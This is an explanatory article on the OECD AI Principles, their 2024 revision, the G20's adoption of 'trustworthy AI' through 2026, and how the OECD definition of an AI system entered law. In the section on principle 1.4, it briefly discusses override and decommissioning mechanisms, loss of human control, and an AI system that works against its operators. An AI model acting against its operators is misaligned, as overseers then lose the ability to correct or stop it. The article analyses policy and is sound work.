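# The OECD AI Principles and the G20's adoption of "trustworthy AI"

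## What do the OECD AI Principles say, and what changed in 2024?

The OECD AI Principles consist of five values-based principles on building and using artificial intelligence, meant for everyone involved with it, and five policy recommendations to governments. They form the core of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Ministers adopted the text in May 2019 and revised it in May 2024, largely because systems that generate text, images and video had since arrived.

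The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body dating from 1961. Its 38 members include the United States, Japan, Germany, Chile, Colombia and Türkiye, and the European Union takes part in its work. Governments use the OECD to compare policies and write common standards, and have produced around 460 legal instruments there. An OECD Decision is legally binding on every member that did not abstain from it, while a Recommendation is not legally binding. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a "political commitment", with an expectation that adhering countries "will do their best to implement" the principles.

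A government that adheres to the AI Recommendation and then ignores it breaks no law, and the text contains no penalty or complaints procedure. The duty to report falls on an OECD committee, which must update the organisation's Council on implementation within five years of the latest revision (by May 2029) and at least every ten years after that. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post that gives its writers' own views, defends this arrangement on the grounds that, without legal obligations, each country can fit the principles to its own circumstances at a pace it can manage. This flexibility appeals to governments, but it also means that outsiders can infer rather little from adherence alone about what a government will do.

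The OECD took about a year to draft the principles. It had held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017, and in May 2018 its digital policy committee decided to set up an expert group to work out which principles might build trust in AI. More than 50 people joined, from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their work into a draft, approved it at a special meeting in mid-March, and sent it to the ministers, who adopted it on 22 May 2019. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's.

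Forty-two countries initially signed up to the Principles. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists them as the 36 OECD members of the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since become members. In the 2024 Report, its five-year review of the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) counted 46 Adherents as of December 2023, with Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine among the newcomers. The European Union became the 47th in May 2024. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, bringing the total to 48, although the OECD's overview page still gave 47 in January 2026. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) put the number of non-member Adherents at ten, which is consistent with a total of 48 if the EU is one of the ten.

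### The five values-based principles

The OECD AI Principles use the phrase "trustworthy AI" throughout without defining it. In practice it means AI that meets the five values-based principles. Most of the duties apply to "AI actors", the people and organisations with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, from planning and data collection to retirement. A bank that buys and runs a credit-scoring system is an AI actor, and so is the firm that built it. "Stakeholders" is a broader term that includes anyone the system affects.

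The OECD deliberately left the word "ethics" out of the principles. According to an OECD blog post, ethics depend on values that differ between cultures, so the organisation preferred specific terms such as "fairness" and "transparency". This is not entirely convincing, since people disagree about fairness at least as much as about ethics.

Principle 1.1, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, is the broadest of the five and the one that changed least. Under it, stakeholders should steer AI towards "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet", such as enhancing creativity, bringing in underrepresented populations, reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments. All of that was in the 2019 text. The 2024 revision added "environmental sustainability" to the goals listed at the end of the sentence. In the 2024 Report, the OECD pointed to AI's energy and water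 use, its greenhouse gas emissions and the disposal of its hardware, and read the principle as an endorsement of energy-efficient AI designs. That is an interpretation, as the principle itself doesn't mention energy-efficient designs or data centres.

The second principle was headed "Human-centred values and fairness" in 2019. The heading now refers to the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and counts fairness and privacy among them. This mostly matches the 2019 text beneath it, which already required AI actors to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and listed examples from dignity and non-discrimination to privacy and labour rights. The OECD added privacy to the heading because governments ranked it among their main worries about generative AI.

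The substance of principle 1.2 changed in its second half. The 2019 drafters wanted safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The current wording is "human agency and oversight", and the safeguards should now also cover uses outside a system's intended purpose and misuse, whether intentional or unintentional. By intentional misuse the OECD had in mind people who exploit AI for cyber-attacks or disinformation, and by unintentional misuse such things as human error and technical failure. This moves some responsibility onto developers for what strangers do with their products. It matters most for general-purpose models, which hardly have an intended purpose to stray from. (The revision also brought misinformation into principle 1.2, a change that has proved more contentious than the rest.)

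The OECD described the 2024 changes to Principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, as clarifications, which understates the revision. Some of the changes do clarify the text. For example, AI actors should now tell people about a system's "capabilities and limitations", where in 2019 they only had to foster a general understanding of it. But the 2019 text also specifically provided for people harmed by a system, such as someone refused a loan, to be able to challenge the outcome using "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it.

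In the current text, that plain-language explanation goes to everyone affected, to help them understand the output, and also covers the sources of data, but it is now required only "where feasible and useful". A person who wants to challenge a result now gets "information" that enables a challenge, but this need not be plain or set out the logic. More people are therefore due an explanation than before, but the refused applicant's claim to one is weaker on a literal reading. It is hard to say how much weaker, because the 2019 version already had general qualifiers about context and the state of the art.

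### Override, repair, decommission

Principle 1.4 covers robustness, security and safety. Its first sentence, nearly unchanged from 2019, says that AI systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions. The 2024 revision moved the two paragraphs that followed, on traceability and risk management, to principle 1.5. It replaced them with two clauses, one on information integrity and one on what happens when a system goes wrong.

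Under the latter clause, mechanisms "should be in place, as appropriate" to safely override, repair or decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". According to paragraph 51 of the 2024 Report, the drafters proposed the clause in light of discussions about the possibility of humans losing control over AI systems. This had been a key topic at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government convened in November 2023, and was due to come up again at summits in Korea and France.

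The clause on "undesired behaviour" does not mention loss of control. The phrase is loose enough to cover both a chatbot that insults customers and a system that works against its operators, so a government could accept the clause while thinking only about the chatbot. The OECD blog post presents the principles as a response to tangible risks, such as cybersecurity and privacy violations, "rather than hypothetical scenarios", and in 2024 many officials would have considered loss of control hypothetical. The two accounts of the revision do not strictly contradict each other, but the clause does not prove that governments had accepted the loss-of-control argument.

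The clause also does not specify who or what does the overriding. In its background notes on the revision, the OECD wrote of systems being overridden and repaired "by human interaction". The principle omits that phrase, so an automatic cut-off would seem to satisfy it. The current principle 1.4 also names no responsible party. The 2019 version did ("AI actors should..."), but only in the two paragraphs that have since moved. Responsibility now depends on principle 1.5, which makes AI actors accountable for all the principles according to their roles. If one company trains a model, a second hosts it and a third builds a product on it, the text does not specify which of them must be able to switch it off.

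The clause also contains the qualifier "as appropriate", which does not appear in the 2024 Report's description of what the clause should do. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download, it can no longer repair or retire the copies. The qualifier could be read to mean that an override mechanism is not appropriate for such models, so the clause does not apply to them. It could also be read to mean that a developer should not release a risky model in a form that nobody can recall.

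### Accountability, and how much the qualifiers leave open

In 2019 principle 1.5 was a single sentence making AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles. It is now the longest of the five, mostly because it took in text from principle 1.4. AI actors should ensure traceability by keeping track of datasets, processes and decisions well enough for someone to analyse a system's outputs later and answer questions about them. They should also manage risk systematically at every phase of the lifecycle.

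Moving record-keeping from the robustness principle to the accountability principle widened its purpose. It had been a means of making systems safe, but it now supports all five principles, so a developer's records should also help answer questions about, say, privacy or discrimination. The OECD explained that work on accountability since 2019 had shown that traceability and risk management "apply across all value-based Principles".

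The 2024 update also changed the list of risks, which in 2019 was "privacy, digital security, safety and bias". It added human rights, labour rights and intellectual property rights, the last of which had become a much greater concern with generative AI. It also replaced "bias" with "harmful bias", which the OECD explained as bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination or that reinforces stereotypes. The narrower term makes technical sense because any system that learns from data has to favour some patterns over others, so a duty to remove every bias would be impossible to meet. But somebody must now decide which biases are harmful, and the first to decide will usually be the company that built the system.

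AI actors should also adopt "responsible business conduct", on which the OECD has separate standards, and co-operate where appropriate with suppliers, users and others. The OECD's 2024 Report gives hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions as examples of these parties, so the principle extends well beyond the firms that write the software.

Nearly every duty in the five principles carries a qualifier such as "appropriate to the context", "consistent with the state of the art", "based on their roles" or "as needed". Some qualifiers are stricter than others. "Consistent with the state of the art" sets a standard that rises over time. A developer who cannot explain a model's decision today because nobody knows how to does not fall short, but would once good methods exist. "Where technically feasible" works in much the same way, and an outside expert could at least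 check a claim that something isn't feasible. "As appropriate" has no comparable test, so whoever applies the principle decides what it requires. Since the Recommendation sets up no body to rule on disputes, that decision stands unless a national law or regulator addresses the point.

There is a decent argument for writing it this way all the same. The same five principles have to fit a small shop with a chatbot and a company that trains the largest models, in countries with very different legal systems, and the OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time". A more exact text would probably have needed rewriting well before 2024. (One part did: the Council had already replaced the definition of an AI system in November 2023.)

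### The five recommendations to governments

The second half of the text concerns public policy, with special attention to small and medium-sized businesses. Governments should:

- invest in AI research and development, and encourage private investment in it (2.1);
- foster an inclusive "AI-enabling ecosystem" of data, computing power, connectivity and shared knowledge (2.2);
- shape a policy environment that helps trustworthy AI to move from research into use, and that works across borders (2.3);
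- build people's skills and prepare for changes in the labour market, with support for workers who lose their jobs (2.4);
- co-operate internationally, including on technical standards and on comparable ways of measuring AI (2.5).

The recommendations to governments changed less in 2024. The OECD added open science and open-source tools to 2.1 because it judged both critical to AI's development so far. It also added an explicit mention of computing infrastructure to 2.2, which the 2019 text had covered only under the general heading of digital technologies.

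The larger addition is to 2.3, where governments should now work towards "interoperable" policy. The OECD blog post describes this as regulations that may be "different but not conflicting", so that a company can operate under several of them at once. There were far fewer rules to reconcile five years earlier. By the time of the revision, the OECD's database held more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives from over 70 countries and jurisdictions, according to its press release (OECD, 2024).

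Some recommendations in this half are worded more strongly than others. Under 2.1 governments "should consider" long-term public investment, which they can do without investing anything, while under 2.4 they "should take steps" to ensure a fair transition for workers, which is harder to claim without having acted.

### Misinformation and free speech

The 2024 revision added provisions on false information to two of the principles. Principle 1.2 now includes "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI" as part of respecting human rights and democratic values. Principle 1.4 now calls for mechanisms, "where technically feasible", to bolster "information integrity", the OECD's term for people's ability to obtain accurate, evidence-based and plural information. Both provisions include a condition about respecting freedom of expression.

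The OECD justified these changes by pointing to the risks of generative AI. Synthetic content was becoming more realistic and convincing, and the OECD feared that people would use it to distort public debate and markets, incite violence and undermine democratic processes. It saw the proviso on freedom of expression as consistent with countering these harms rather than as a concession. Freedom of expression includes seeking and receiving information as well as imparting it, so on this view a public that cannot find reliable information has lost part of that freedom.

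The United States is an OECD member and adheres to the revised text, which ministers adopted while President Biden was in office. The Trump administration took a different line in July 2025, when the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for revising the country's main guidance on AI risk, the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. The White House reasoned that AI systems should be built with free expression in mind from the start, and that government policy must not interfere with that aim.

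The OECD text has closely related language on all three subjects on that list. The 2024 revision added misinformation and environmental sustainability. The language on diversity and underrepresented groups is older, and the first Trump administration agreed to it in 2019. Misinformation may not have been the White House's main concern. FedScoop reported that a senior official named diversity, equity and inclusion as the "main" target of a related effort on federal purchasing of AI, though that remark was not about the NIST framework.

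There is no legal conflict, because the Recommendation is not binding and the NIST framework is a separate document. The United States has not rejected everything in the two clauses either, since both include freedom of expression. The disagreement is about whether official concern with misinformation protects free speech or threatens it. The OECD's answer depends on someone being able to tell false information from unpopular opinion without favouring a side, and the White House evidently does not trust governments to do that. Under the principles, AI actors should address misinformation and respect free expression, but the text gives no way to decide cases where the two conflict.

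The American revision has been slow to appear. As of August 2026, NIST's website still showed the 2023 text of the framework, under a notice that listed the White House's instruction and described a new version as "in progress".

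## Why could the whole G20 agree to "trustworthy AI", and does it still?

In June 2019 China, Russia and Saudi Arabia accepted nearly the same principles that the OECD's members had adopted in May, including the words "democratic values". This committed them to little, because the G20 version is non-binding and defines none of its terms. It also gives full support only to the half about how people should build and use AI, not the half about what governments should do. The G20 has never withdrawn the principles, and ministers cited them again in September 2026. But the ministers only "acknowledged" principles that leaders used to "reaffirm", and the surrounding text no longer mentioned human rights.

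In 2019 the G20 (Group of Twenty) consisted of 19 countries and the European Union; the African Union joined in 2023. The group has no founding treaty or permanent staff, a different member chairs it each year, and its statements normally need every member's consent. Eleven of the 19 countries belonged to the OECD in 2019, and Argentina and Brazil had signed the Recommendation as non-members. The six countries left to persuade were China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

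### The agreement in Japan

Japan chaired the G20 in 2019 and brought its trade and digital economy ministers together for the first time, in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June. AI was new to the agenda. On the opening day, The Japan Times (2019) described it as still an open question whether ministers could agree on the OECD's principles, which China and Russia had not signed. They agreed that day, according to a Kyodo report in CAIDP's *G20 and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of G20 provisions on AI.

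The G20 ministers' statement (2019) committed the ministers to a "human-centered" approach to AI, guided by a set of non-binding G20 AI Principles attached as an annex. Three weeks later in Osaka, the G20 leaders' declaration (2019) made the same commitment and welcomed the principles, again calling them non-binding.

Ministers settled the text on the first day, which suggests that officials had done most of the negotiating beforehand. Yoichi Iida of Japan led those discussions, according to his introduction at a UN forum later that year (IGF, *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Science|Business' *Step by step, world leaders strive to find consensus on AI development* reports that an earlier draft described the G20 text as "based on" the OECD's work. Negotiators changed this to "drawn from" because China, Russia and other non-members did not want to seem to endorse a statement by an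 organisation they had not joined. Their objection was about whose statement it was, so it is not evidence that China or Russia liked or disliked the contents.

China also had some stake in the forum. The G20's talks on the digital economy began under China's presidency in 2016, and the Bennett School (2025) traces the cooperative tone of later AI texts to that year's language on a "New Industrial Revolution". Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, reports that 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 contain no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance, and takes this as a sign that AI need not follow the logic of great-power competition. But every member has to accept the wording of these documents, so a sentence about beating a rival would be unlikely to make it into the final text. The finding is therefore weak evidence about what the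 same governments do elsewhere.

G20 members sometimes refuse to join an initiative. *AI and the G20* (Stal, 2024) recounts that at Osaka, India and South Africa boycotted the Osaka Track, a Japanese initiative on moving data across borders, because they worried about digital sovereignty and fair development. Rules on data flows could have limited what those countries did with their own markets, while the AI principles did not require any country to change anything.

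### "Supports" and "takes note of"

The annex, *G20 AI Principles* (2019), follows the OECD's wording closely and credits the source in a footnote. The G20 added the most important sentence at the top, where it "supports" the principles in Section 1 and "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2. In UN usage, taking note expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The governments therefore endorsed what developers, banks and hospitals ought to do with AI, but did little more than acknowledge the recommendations addressed to governments.

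The reason for the split has to be inferred. Section 2 directs governments to invest, retrain workers and review their regulations. It also names the OECD as a place to co-operate, which non-members had an obvious reason to resist. Its call for comparable metrics to "assess progress in the implementation of these principles" is the G20 annex's only provision on checking results. The annex has no equivalent of the OECD committee's duty to report on implementation.

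The annex also leaves out the OECD's definitions of "AI system", "AI actors" and "stakeholders", though it uses all three terms. The omission matters most for "AI actors". The OECD definition plainly covers a police force that runs facial recognition, but a government reading only the G20 text could take the term to mean companies. The drafters may simply have wanted a short annex.

The annex also omits the OECD's statement that the five principles are complementary and "should be considered as a whole". This shorter omission may matter as much, because it makes it easier for a government to point to its record on security and robustness and pass over the principle on rights.

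### How "democratic values" survived

The G20 version kept the wording of that principle, which says AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values" throughout a system's life. When the OECD announced its own text, the news report *America and its economic allies have announced five "democratic" principles for AI* contrasted it with China's use of AI for facial recognition and for surveillance of ethnic groups. China accepted the same wording in the G20 version a few weeks later. According to the OECD, its secretary-general, Angel Gurría, told the leaders in Osaka that they were affirming an AI that "respects ethical and democratic values".

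The annex's wording may explain why this was possible, though this too is inference. The annex does not define democratic values. The Chinese Communist Party lists both democracy and the rule of law among its "core socialist values", so the Chinese government could accept the words without accepting what a Danish or Canadian reader would understand by them. The annex also places the duty on AI actors and not expressly on states. Since the annex is non-binding and nobody reviews compliance, accepting the phrase carried little risk, while removing it would have meant objecting to democratic values in front of 19 other members.

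The agreement is therefore poor evidence of shared values. It still has some use, because critics of surveillance in Russia or Saudi Arabia can quote a sentence that the country's government accepted. Saudi Arabia has since gone further than the annex required. It chaired the G20 in 2020, when digital ministers collected examples of national policies that advanced the principles, and in 2025 it adhered to the OECD Recommendation, including its definitions.

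### What the word "trustworthy" does

"Trustworthy" is a label for AI that meets the principles, but it is also part of an economic argument. In its preamble, the OECD calls the trustworthiness of AI systems a key factor in their "diffusion and adoption" and wants to make it "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The G20 ministers also wanted to foster public trust to realise the technology's full potential.

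This argument probably helped the phrase gain acceptance. Governments that care about rights and governments that care about market share can both want trustworthy AI without agreeing on why. But adoption depends on whether people trust a system, which is different from whether it deserves their trust. An advertising campaign could increase trust in a system without making it more trustworthy. The five principles concern whether a system deserves trust, but the economic case for them requires only that people trust it.

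Some philosophers object to the phrase itself. Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, shortly before the OECD adopted its principles. In a newspaper article that month, *Ethics Washing Made in Europe*, Metzinger called trustworthy AI a marketing story and a conceptual confusion, because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Metzinger added that companies and governments that behave badly will do so more effectively once they have good, robust AI.

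Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) gives a fuller argument, testing AI against three accounts of trust. On the affective account, you trust someone when you count on their goodwill, and AI has no emotions from which goodwill could come. On the normative account, you trust someone you could rightly hold responsible for letting you down, and nobody can rightly hold a machine responsible. AI does meet the rational account, which requires only a well-founded expectation that the other party will perform, but Ryan argues that this is reliance rather than trust, the same attitude one has to a sturdy shelf. Ryan also warns that calling the machine trustworthy draws attention away from the people who built it and use it.

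Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) reply in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that trustworthiness doesn't require a mind. In their view, being trustworthy means meeting one's obligations, and things with functions have obligations of a kind. A heart ought to pump blood, and a diagnostic system ought to detect disease. An AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets these function-based obligations, which would explain why safety and explainability appear so often in policy documents. The account seems to handle bad functions less well. Software designed to identify members of an ethnic minority appears to meet its obligations if it does so accurately, unless it also violates some standard that doesn't come from its function.

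The objection has limited force against the OECD and G20 texts because they place most duties on AI actors. Replacing "trustworthy AI" with "AI that meets these principles" throughout would not change any duty. Principle 1.5 makes people and organisations accountable for how their systems work, as Ryan wants. Metzinger's point about bad governments is harder to answer. Robustness and record-keeping are as useful to a repressive ministry as to a hospital. Only the principles on benefits and rights concern a system's purpose, and the G20 dropped the instruction to read all five principles together.

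### Reaffirmed but never revised

G20 leaders reaffirmed the principles in New Delhi in 2023, where they also promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach", as Deccan Herald's *G20 leaders call for global governance for AI* reported. They did so again in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, this time alongside UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. There they also listed what governments must address to ensure "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, including human rights, explainability, accountability, human oversight, biases and privacy. This is the closest the G20 has come to explaining "trustworthy", but it is only a list of topics, so a government could "address" human oversight either by requiring it or by deciding that it costs too much.

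The G20 Johannesburg declaration (2025) repeated the list word for word and reaffirmed the principles again. The United States stayed away from that summit, so the reaffirmation is not evidence of the second Trump administration's view.

None of these declarations took up the OECD's 2024 revision in its passages on AI. The G20 ministerial declaration (2024) from Maceió, Brazil, issued four months after the revision, comes closest. It deals at length with disinformation and with "information integrity", a term the OECD had just added to its principles. But the ministers defined the term in their own words, credited UNESCO's contribution, and treated it under a separate heading from AI. On AI, they reaffirmed the G20 principles without mentioning that the OECD had changed the original. The leaders' phrase "appropriate human oversight" also resembles the OECD's new wording, but they had already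 used it in New Delhi, before the revision.

The G20 still has the 2019 text, which contains no clause on overriding or decommissioning a system that misbehaves, and nothing on misinformation. The older version is stronger on one point: someone refused a loan, for example, has a claim to a plain explanation. The OECD has since weakened that provision, so countries in both groups have endorsed two different versions of it.

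### Chapel Hill, September 2026

The United States chaired the G20 in 2026 and invited ministers to Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. As the meeting opened, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the US would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser and one of the hosts, had publicly welcomed the OECD principles in 2019 on behalf of the first Trump administration.

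The ministers agreed on three texts. The main one, the G20 *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026), acknowledges "previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles". *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026), which concern skills and jobs, also cite the principles. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), on how governments should support and regulate new technology, do not cite them. Acknowledging earlier work is weaker than reaffirming it, since one can acknowledge a document without agreeing with it. Even so, the host administration agreed to keep the reference, although it has little liking for this kind of language.

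"Trustworthy" is still common by comparison. It occurs nine times in the main statement and three times in the Carolina Principles, though "reliable" is the preferred word in the Prosperity Objectives. But much of what gave the word its meaning is gone. None of the three texts mentions human rights or democratic values, and each refers to "fundamental freedoms" instead. The main statement does call for privacy, data protection and "transparent institutional accountability" when governments adopt AI. But it often applies "trustworthy" to adoption or deployment, as in "broad and trustworthy adoption", which gives the philosophers' complaint more force than it had in 2019. The earlier text at least named actors and gave them duties, whereas if adoption turned out to be untrustworthy, it would be hard to say who had failed, or at what.

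The ministers in Chapel Hill also relied more on the market, affirming that consumers will decide through free competition which AI models best meet their needs. The OECD preamble had already treated trustworthiness as something firms could compete on, but the OECD principles gave them a standard to compete by. The ministers mentioned technical standards alongside competition but didn't specify what those standards should contain.

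The Carolina Principles do not explicitly call on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although several reports described them that way, including The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg story, and TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Under the text, governments aim to apply existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate" and to focus new regulation on "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. They should also weigh the drawbacks of delaying adoption. These provisions favour existing regulators, but a government that thinks advanced AI raises novel problems could set up a new body and remain within the text. Without the drafts, one can't tell whether Canada or anyone else persuaded the US to drop a stronger version.

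The breadth of the agreement is also a little uncertain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we had all 20 countries agree", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), but the G20 has 19 countries and two regional unions. President Trump had said in November 2025 that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit. All three texts are in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", which would be accurate even if a member were absent, and the statement does not list the participants.

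China's consent was not automatic. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reported that in the same week China accepted only part of a G20 finance statement, objecting to language on trade imbalances and debt. The technology texts gave it less to object to, since they call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies and describe most forms of co-operation as voluntary. In 2019 the G20 reached agreement by leaving the key terms undefined and the duties unenforced, and in 2026 it did so again with fewer duties. The leaders have yet to take up the ministers' work and will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026.

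## Is there now a shared international definition of AI?

The OECD's definition of an "AI system" is the closest thing to a shared one. The OECD rewrote it in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both use the new wording with small changes. US federal law still has the 2019 wording, and the G20 annex has no definition. Governments that use the same wording can still disagree about which systems it covers, because that depends on whether a system "infers" something, and the European Commission reads that word more narrowly than the OECD does.

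### What changed between 2019 and 2023

The OECD chose from the start to define an "AI system" rather than "AI", because a system is more tangible and easier to make policy about. The first version came with the Recommendation in May 2019. Four years later, officials preparing the five-year review revised the definition early, separately from the rest. They wanted it to fit generative AI and to be ready while the EU and Japan were working on their own rules, which the OECD hoped would align with it. The Council adopted the new version on 8 November 2023.

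| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | "make" the outputs below | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | the same, plus "content" |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
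| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum the following March. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a blog post that sets out the memorandum's main points, distinguishes several ways for a system to have an objective. An objective is explicit when a developer programs it in directly, such as a score to maximise. It can also be implicit in rules. A driving system with a rule to stop at red lights may contain nothing about avoiding accidents, which is the rule's purpose. An objective can also be implicit in training data, as when a language model learns to imitate human text and picks up objectives its engineers may not know about.

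The term "human-defined" fitted these last cases badly. But according to the memorandum, a system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who started its development, so the OECD did not mean that machines have purposes of their own.

"Infers" is the most important change and the hardest to define. In the OECD's first explanation, a system infers how to generate an output when it runs an input through one or more models. An image classifier, for example, passes a photograph's pixels through a neural network and produces a label. The memorandum extended the term to the earlier building phase, when a model is derived from data or other inputs.

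The OECD regards the addition of "content" as a clarification, because text and images technically already count as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It replaced "real" with "physical" partly to match other international texts and partly because virtual environments are also real, since a program acts on them and gets input back.

The definition refers to adaptiveness because some systems keep changing after release, such as a speech recogniser that adjusts to its user's voice. This matters to regulators because a safety test at launch may be a poor guide to the system a year later. The memorandum says that assuring every future version of a system is considerably harder than assuring a fixed one, and suggests building automated tests into the adaptation process. The definition does not require adaptiveness, so a system that never changes after release can still be an AI system.

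### A spreadsheet, a spam filter and an agent

Suppose an accountant types the tax rules into a spreadsheet as fixed formulas. Compare that spreadsheet with a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled, and with a language-model agent that reads its user's email and books and pays for travel.

| Element | Tax spreadsheet | Spam filter | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
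| Objectives | Implicit in the formulas | Explicit: sort messages with few errors | Partly in the user's request, partly implicit in training data |
| Input | Income figures | An incoming email | Requests, web pages, replies from other software |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs | A sum owed | A prediction, often also a decision to move the message | Content and decisions |
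| Can influence an environment | Yes, through what the taxpayer pays | Yes, the inbox | Yes, online and, through its bookings, physically |
| Autonomy | Very little | Some | A lot |
| Adaptiveness | None | Only if it keeps learning | Depends on the design |
| AI system? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

The spreadsheet meets almost every element of the definition and falls outside it only because it does not infer. Even that exclusion is less certain than it might seem, because the memorandum counts as AI "symbolic" or "knowledge-based" systems, in which the program reasons from rules that people supply.

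If the accountant moved the same tax rules into an expert system, a program that stores rules as statements and works out which ones to combine for each taxpayer, the result would probably count as AI. It might still give every taxpayer the same answer as the spreadsheet. Other programs fall in between, such as a spreadsheet with several hundred nested conditions. The OECD post acknowledges that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum.

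The OECD's explanation of inference is also somewhat circular. A system infers by running input through a model, but the memorandum describes an AI model as the component a system uses to make inferences. This doesn't help someone who is unsure whether a set of formulas counts as a model.

The spam filter is an easy case because the memorandum lists "simple classifiers" among systems with explicit objectives. The agent clearly falls under the definition too, but it is harder to describe. The agent may keep notes on what its user likes while its underlying model stays fixed. The memorandum links adaptiveness to systems whose models keep evolving, which suggests that such an agent hasn't adapted after deployment, even though its behaviour changes. The definition also gives no way to tell where the agent ends and the other software it uses begins, which could matter when regulators work out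 which companies are responsible for it.

### How the definition entered law

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Article 3(1) matches the OECD's wording on objectives, inference, outputs and environments, but makes autonomy part of the definition: an AI system "is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness". The OECD mentions autonomy in a separate sentence about how systems vary. The EU kept the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had just dropped because readers might have taken it to mean that a single system's autonomy goes up and down.

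The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat some autonomy as a necessary condition, so a machine that people control manually throughout is not an AI system under the EU AI Act. The condition is easy to meet, since a program that waits for someone to enter data and then produces a recommendation by itself has enough autonomy.

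The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, made even fewer changes. In Article 2 of its AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024), it wrote that outputs "may" influence environments, where the OECD wrote "can". The convention's explanatory report gives the quality of the OECD's work and the benefits of common terminology as reasons for using the OECD's text. It also cautions that the definition is "not meant to give universal meaning" to the term.

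The convention would be a binding treaty, but it had not entered into force by October 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to the European criminal law journal eucrim. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan and Canada, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026.

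US federal law has an older version of the definition, dating from January 2021, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). It keeps "human-defined" objectives and "real" environments and doesn't mention content. Congress also added a description of how AI works, in which systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use "model inference" to formulate options. The American text thus included inference almost three years before the OECD added "infer" to its own definition.

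The addition may make the American definition narrower, because an expert system with hand-written rules doesn't obviously build its models through automated analysis. The absence of the word "content" has probably mattered less. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the statutory definition and defined generative AI as a class of AI models, so the White House evidently thought the statutory definition could include it.

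Colorado's AI act of 2024 and the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 both took "explicit or implicit" objectives and "infers" from the 2023 wording, but left out autonomy and adaptiveness. An American company could therefore face the 2019 wording in federal law and something close to the 2023 wording in state law.

### The Commission's narrower reading

Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, excludes systems that rely on rules "defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically. This rules out a tax spreadsheet, and the Commission's guidelines list standard spreadsheet software without AI features among the excluded products. The guidelines give a trained spam filter as an example of an AI system.

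The guidelines also exclude some programs that do infer, on the grounds that they have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. Examples include machine learning that speeds up a physics-based weather simulation and a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The European Commission accepts that simple predictors like the temperature program may technically rely on machine learning, but excludes them because of their basic performance, even though Article 3(1) contains no performance test.

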